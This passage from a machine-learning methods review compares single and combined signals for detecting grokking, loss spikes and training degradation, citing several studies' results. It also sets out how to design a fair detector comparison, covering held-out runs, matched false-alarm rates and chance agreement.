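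The first score measures whether a signal distinguishes the runs that will grok, and the second measures whether it raises an alarm before they grok, which is what a stage detector needs to do. The second comparison was not quite fair to the norm, however, because the norm's threshold produced no alarms on the new seeds and so no longer gave a 50% false-alarm rate. Wang and colleagues say that a fully fair comparison would require recalibrating the threshold for each signal.

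### Combined detectors and the choice of baseline

No published study appears to have tested a combined detector against the best single signal on learning stages whose timing is known. The closest test, in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026), concerns damage to a language model. Its training runs start from a shared healthy run and then degrade in one of three ways. The study combined several measures of the rank of the model's activations into one alarm, calibrated it on some seeds and tested it on another. It compared this alarm with a simple threshold on held-out loss, the loss on text the model does not train on.

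| What went wrong | Combined rank alarm (steps after the change) | Held-out loss alarm (steps after the change) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | 10–20 | 10 |
| Duplicated data | 20–30 | 20–30 |
| Different kind of text | 20–60 | 10 |
| Nothing (healthy run) | False alarms at steps 60, 450 and 460 | No alarm |

The loss detected the damage at least as fast in every case and raised no false alarms. The combination did not include the loss, so the test does not show whether adding rank measures to the loss would help. The rank measures gave some information about the kind of damage, because they moved in different directions in different cases.

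The study also shows how a weak baseline can make a combination look good. A conventional alarm that goes off only when RankMe falls missed the duplicated data entirely. The combined alarm is a clear improvement on that baseline but has no advantage over held-out loss in detection.

Simple signals often perform nearly as well as more elaborate ones. Karlov and Kravatskiy tested advance warnings of loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. An alarm based on the lowest recent loss caught all 23 spikes, as did two more elaborate statistics. The simple alarm had an AUROC of 0.946, and the other two each had 0.960.

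Studies that predict how a run will end, rather than when it will change, have found mixed results from combining signals. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, analysed 23,788 training runs of small image classifiers. Adding gradient and weight signals to the loss and accuracy curves improved predictions for every network and dataset they tried, though the gain ranged from negligible to substantial. They held out 20% of the settings during development for the final tests. This is good evidence that internal signals can contain information that the loss curve lacks, at least when researchers have thousands of labelled runs.

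*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) found less benefit in a set of 300 runs, 100 of which failed. Adding a language model's forecast of failure to the numerical signals raised the AUROC by 0.013 with one model and 0.018 with another, but both confidence intervals included zero.

### Three signals on the same runs

Published dates allow a small comparison between single and combined signals for grokking. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, tracked three signals in eight runs of a transformer learning multiplication modulo 97:

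- ILDR compares how far apart the network's representations of different answers are with how much they vary for the same answer. It gives an alarm when it reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.
- The weight norm gives an alarm when it falls below 75% of its value at step 3,000.
- The slow gradient is a running average of the gradient. It gives an alarm when it falls below half its value at step 3,000.

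Golwala chose these thresholds on a separate seed. ILDR gave an alarm before grokking in all eight runs, by 950 steps on average. The weight norm gave an alarm after grokking in all eight, by 450 steps on average. The slow gradient gave an alarm before grokking in three runs and after it in five. In those three runs, the alarm came at step 3,100, the first check after the baseline, so the apparent lead of about 2,000 steps may come from the choice of baseline.

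Waiting until two of the three signals have gone off works worse as a warning system than using ILDR alone, because it gives an early alarm in only three of the eight runs. Every run grokked, so the data cannot show how often any of these alarms would be false.

The comparison comes out differently if the aim is to date grokking afterwards, because researchers can then correct for each signal's usual lead or lag. The two columns of results below give the root-mean-square error in steps after this correction. The first covers the eight runs, each corrected using the signal's average lead or lag in the other seven. The second covers ten further runs, in which Golwala varied the operation, the modulus or the number of layers, corrected using the averages from all eight runs.

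| Method | Eight original runs | Ten further runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average grokking step, with no signal | 536 | 1,936 |
| Slow gradient | 4,037 | No date in two runs |
| ILDR | 286 | 939 |
| Weight norm | 229 | 273 |
| Average of ILDR and weight norm | 118 | 464 |
| Average of all three | 1,382 | No date in two runs |

On the original runs, averaging ILDR and the weight norm gives roughly half the error of the best single signal. The gain is large because the two signals' errors tend to be in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.6. Adding the slow gradient makes the average far worse than using no signal at all.

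The advantage disappeared in the ten further runs, where the weight norm alone dated grokking more accurately than the pair in eight runs and less accurately in only one. ILDR's lead varied much more between tasks than the weight norm's lag did, so averaging the two made the dates worse. On a harder task, combining permutations, both methods placed grokking more than 13,000 steps too early.

The comparison uses few runs, with a single seed for each of the further settings, and does not cover the LLC, curvature or probes. ILDR also uses labelled test examples, so it is not independent of the test accuracy that defines grokking. Still, the pair looked best on the first eight runs and would have been the wrong choice for the next ten, so a comparison on one task could easily have led researchers to recommend it.

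### Designing a fair comparison

Before running any detector, researchers need to decide which event counts as the transition. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, for example, the restricted loss, which tracks the generalising mechanism, was halfway through its fall about 2,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95%. Researchers should also fix the checkpoint spacing, smoothing, scaling and tolerance in advance, because each can change which signal appears to perform best.

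Development and testing then need separate runs. The development runs are used to choose the signals, learn their weights, correct for their usual leads and lags, and pick the best single signal. The combined detector and the single-signal detector should have the same chance to benefit from tuning.

The test runs should include new tasks as well as new seeds, because a signal that gives early warning on one task may not do so on another. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* measured how much of the weights' movement lay along a single direction. This share began to fall before grokking when the task was to track the depth of nested brackets, but only after grokking on SCAN. The commutator defect, a curvature measure, gave early warnings on SCAN and in all 15 bracket-task runs that grokked.

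Detectors must also have the same false-alarm rate, or the one with the looser threshold will seem more sensitive. Researchers can set this rate on control runs that never go through the transition, ideally with the same learning-rate schedule as the test runs. They need a fair number of controls, because one false alarm in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. They should also report false alarms in a second set of controls not used for calibration, since thresholds can behave differently on new seeds.

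The number of transitions matters just as much. Suppose that out of every 100 transitions, the combined detector alone catches 20, the single signal alone catches 5, and both catch or both miss each of the other 75. Researchers would need about 85 transitions for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Golwala's main comparison had eight transitions, and the test of the residual on new seeds had five.

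If the combination performs better, removing one signal at a time can show where the gain comes from. If performance drops only when the LLC is removed, for example, the other signals may be adding little. This test can mislead when two signals are nearly identical, because removing just one of them may change little. Researchers should therefore also remove related signals together, such as all those that use the test predictions.

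Researchers also need to know how much agreement between signals would arise by chance. Suppose two signals each have four boundaries in a run of 100 checkpoints, and boundaries within three checkpoints of each other count as a match. If the positions are random, about one of the four will match by chance on average. Researchers can estimate this for their own data by shifting one signal's boundaries by a random number of checkpoints, wrapping around at the end of the run, and counting the matches again. This keeps the number and spacing of the boundaries but breaks any real connection between the signals.

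Shifting does not account for shared causes such as the end of warm-up, because it also removes the agreement they produce. Pairing the loss from one seed with the LLC from another is a useful second check. Both runs follow the same schedule, so any agreement that remains is not specific to one run. If the loss and LLC from the same run agree no better than these mixed pairs, their agreement may only reflect the usual course of training.

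Finally, the results should separate transitions that appear in many signals from those that appear in only one. The invented scores below show why.

| Detector | Visible in most signals (40 transitions) | Visible in one signal (10 transitions) | Total (50 transitions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | 38 | 1 | 39 |
| Best single signal | 30 | 7 | 37 |

The combination has the better total but misses nine of the ten transitions in the second group, which may include those researchers most want to find. Researchers should use the development runs to sort the transitions into groups. If they sorted them by which signals responded in the test runs, a transition that every signal happened to miss would belong to neither group, and both detectors would look better than they are.
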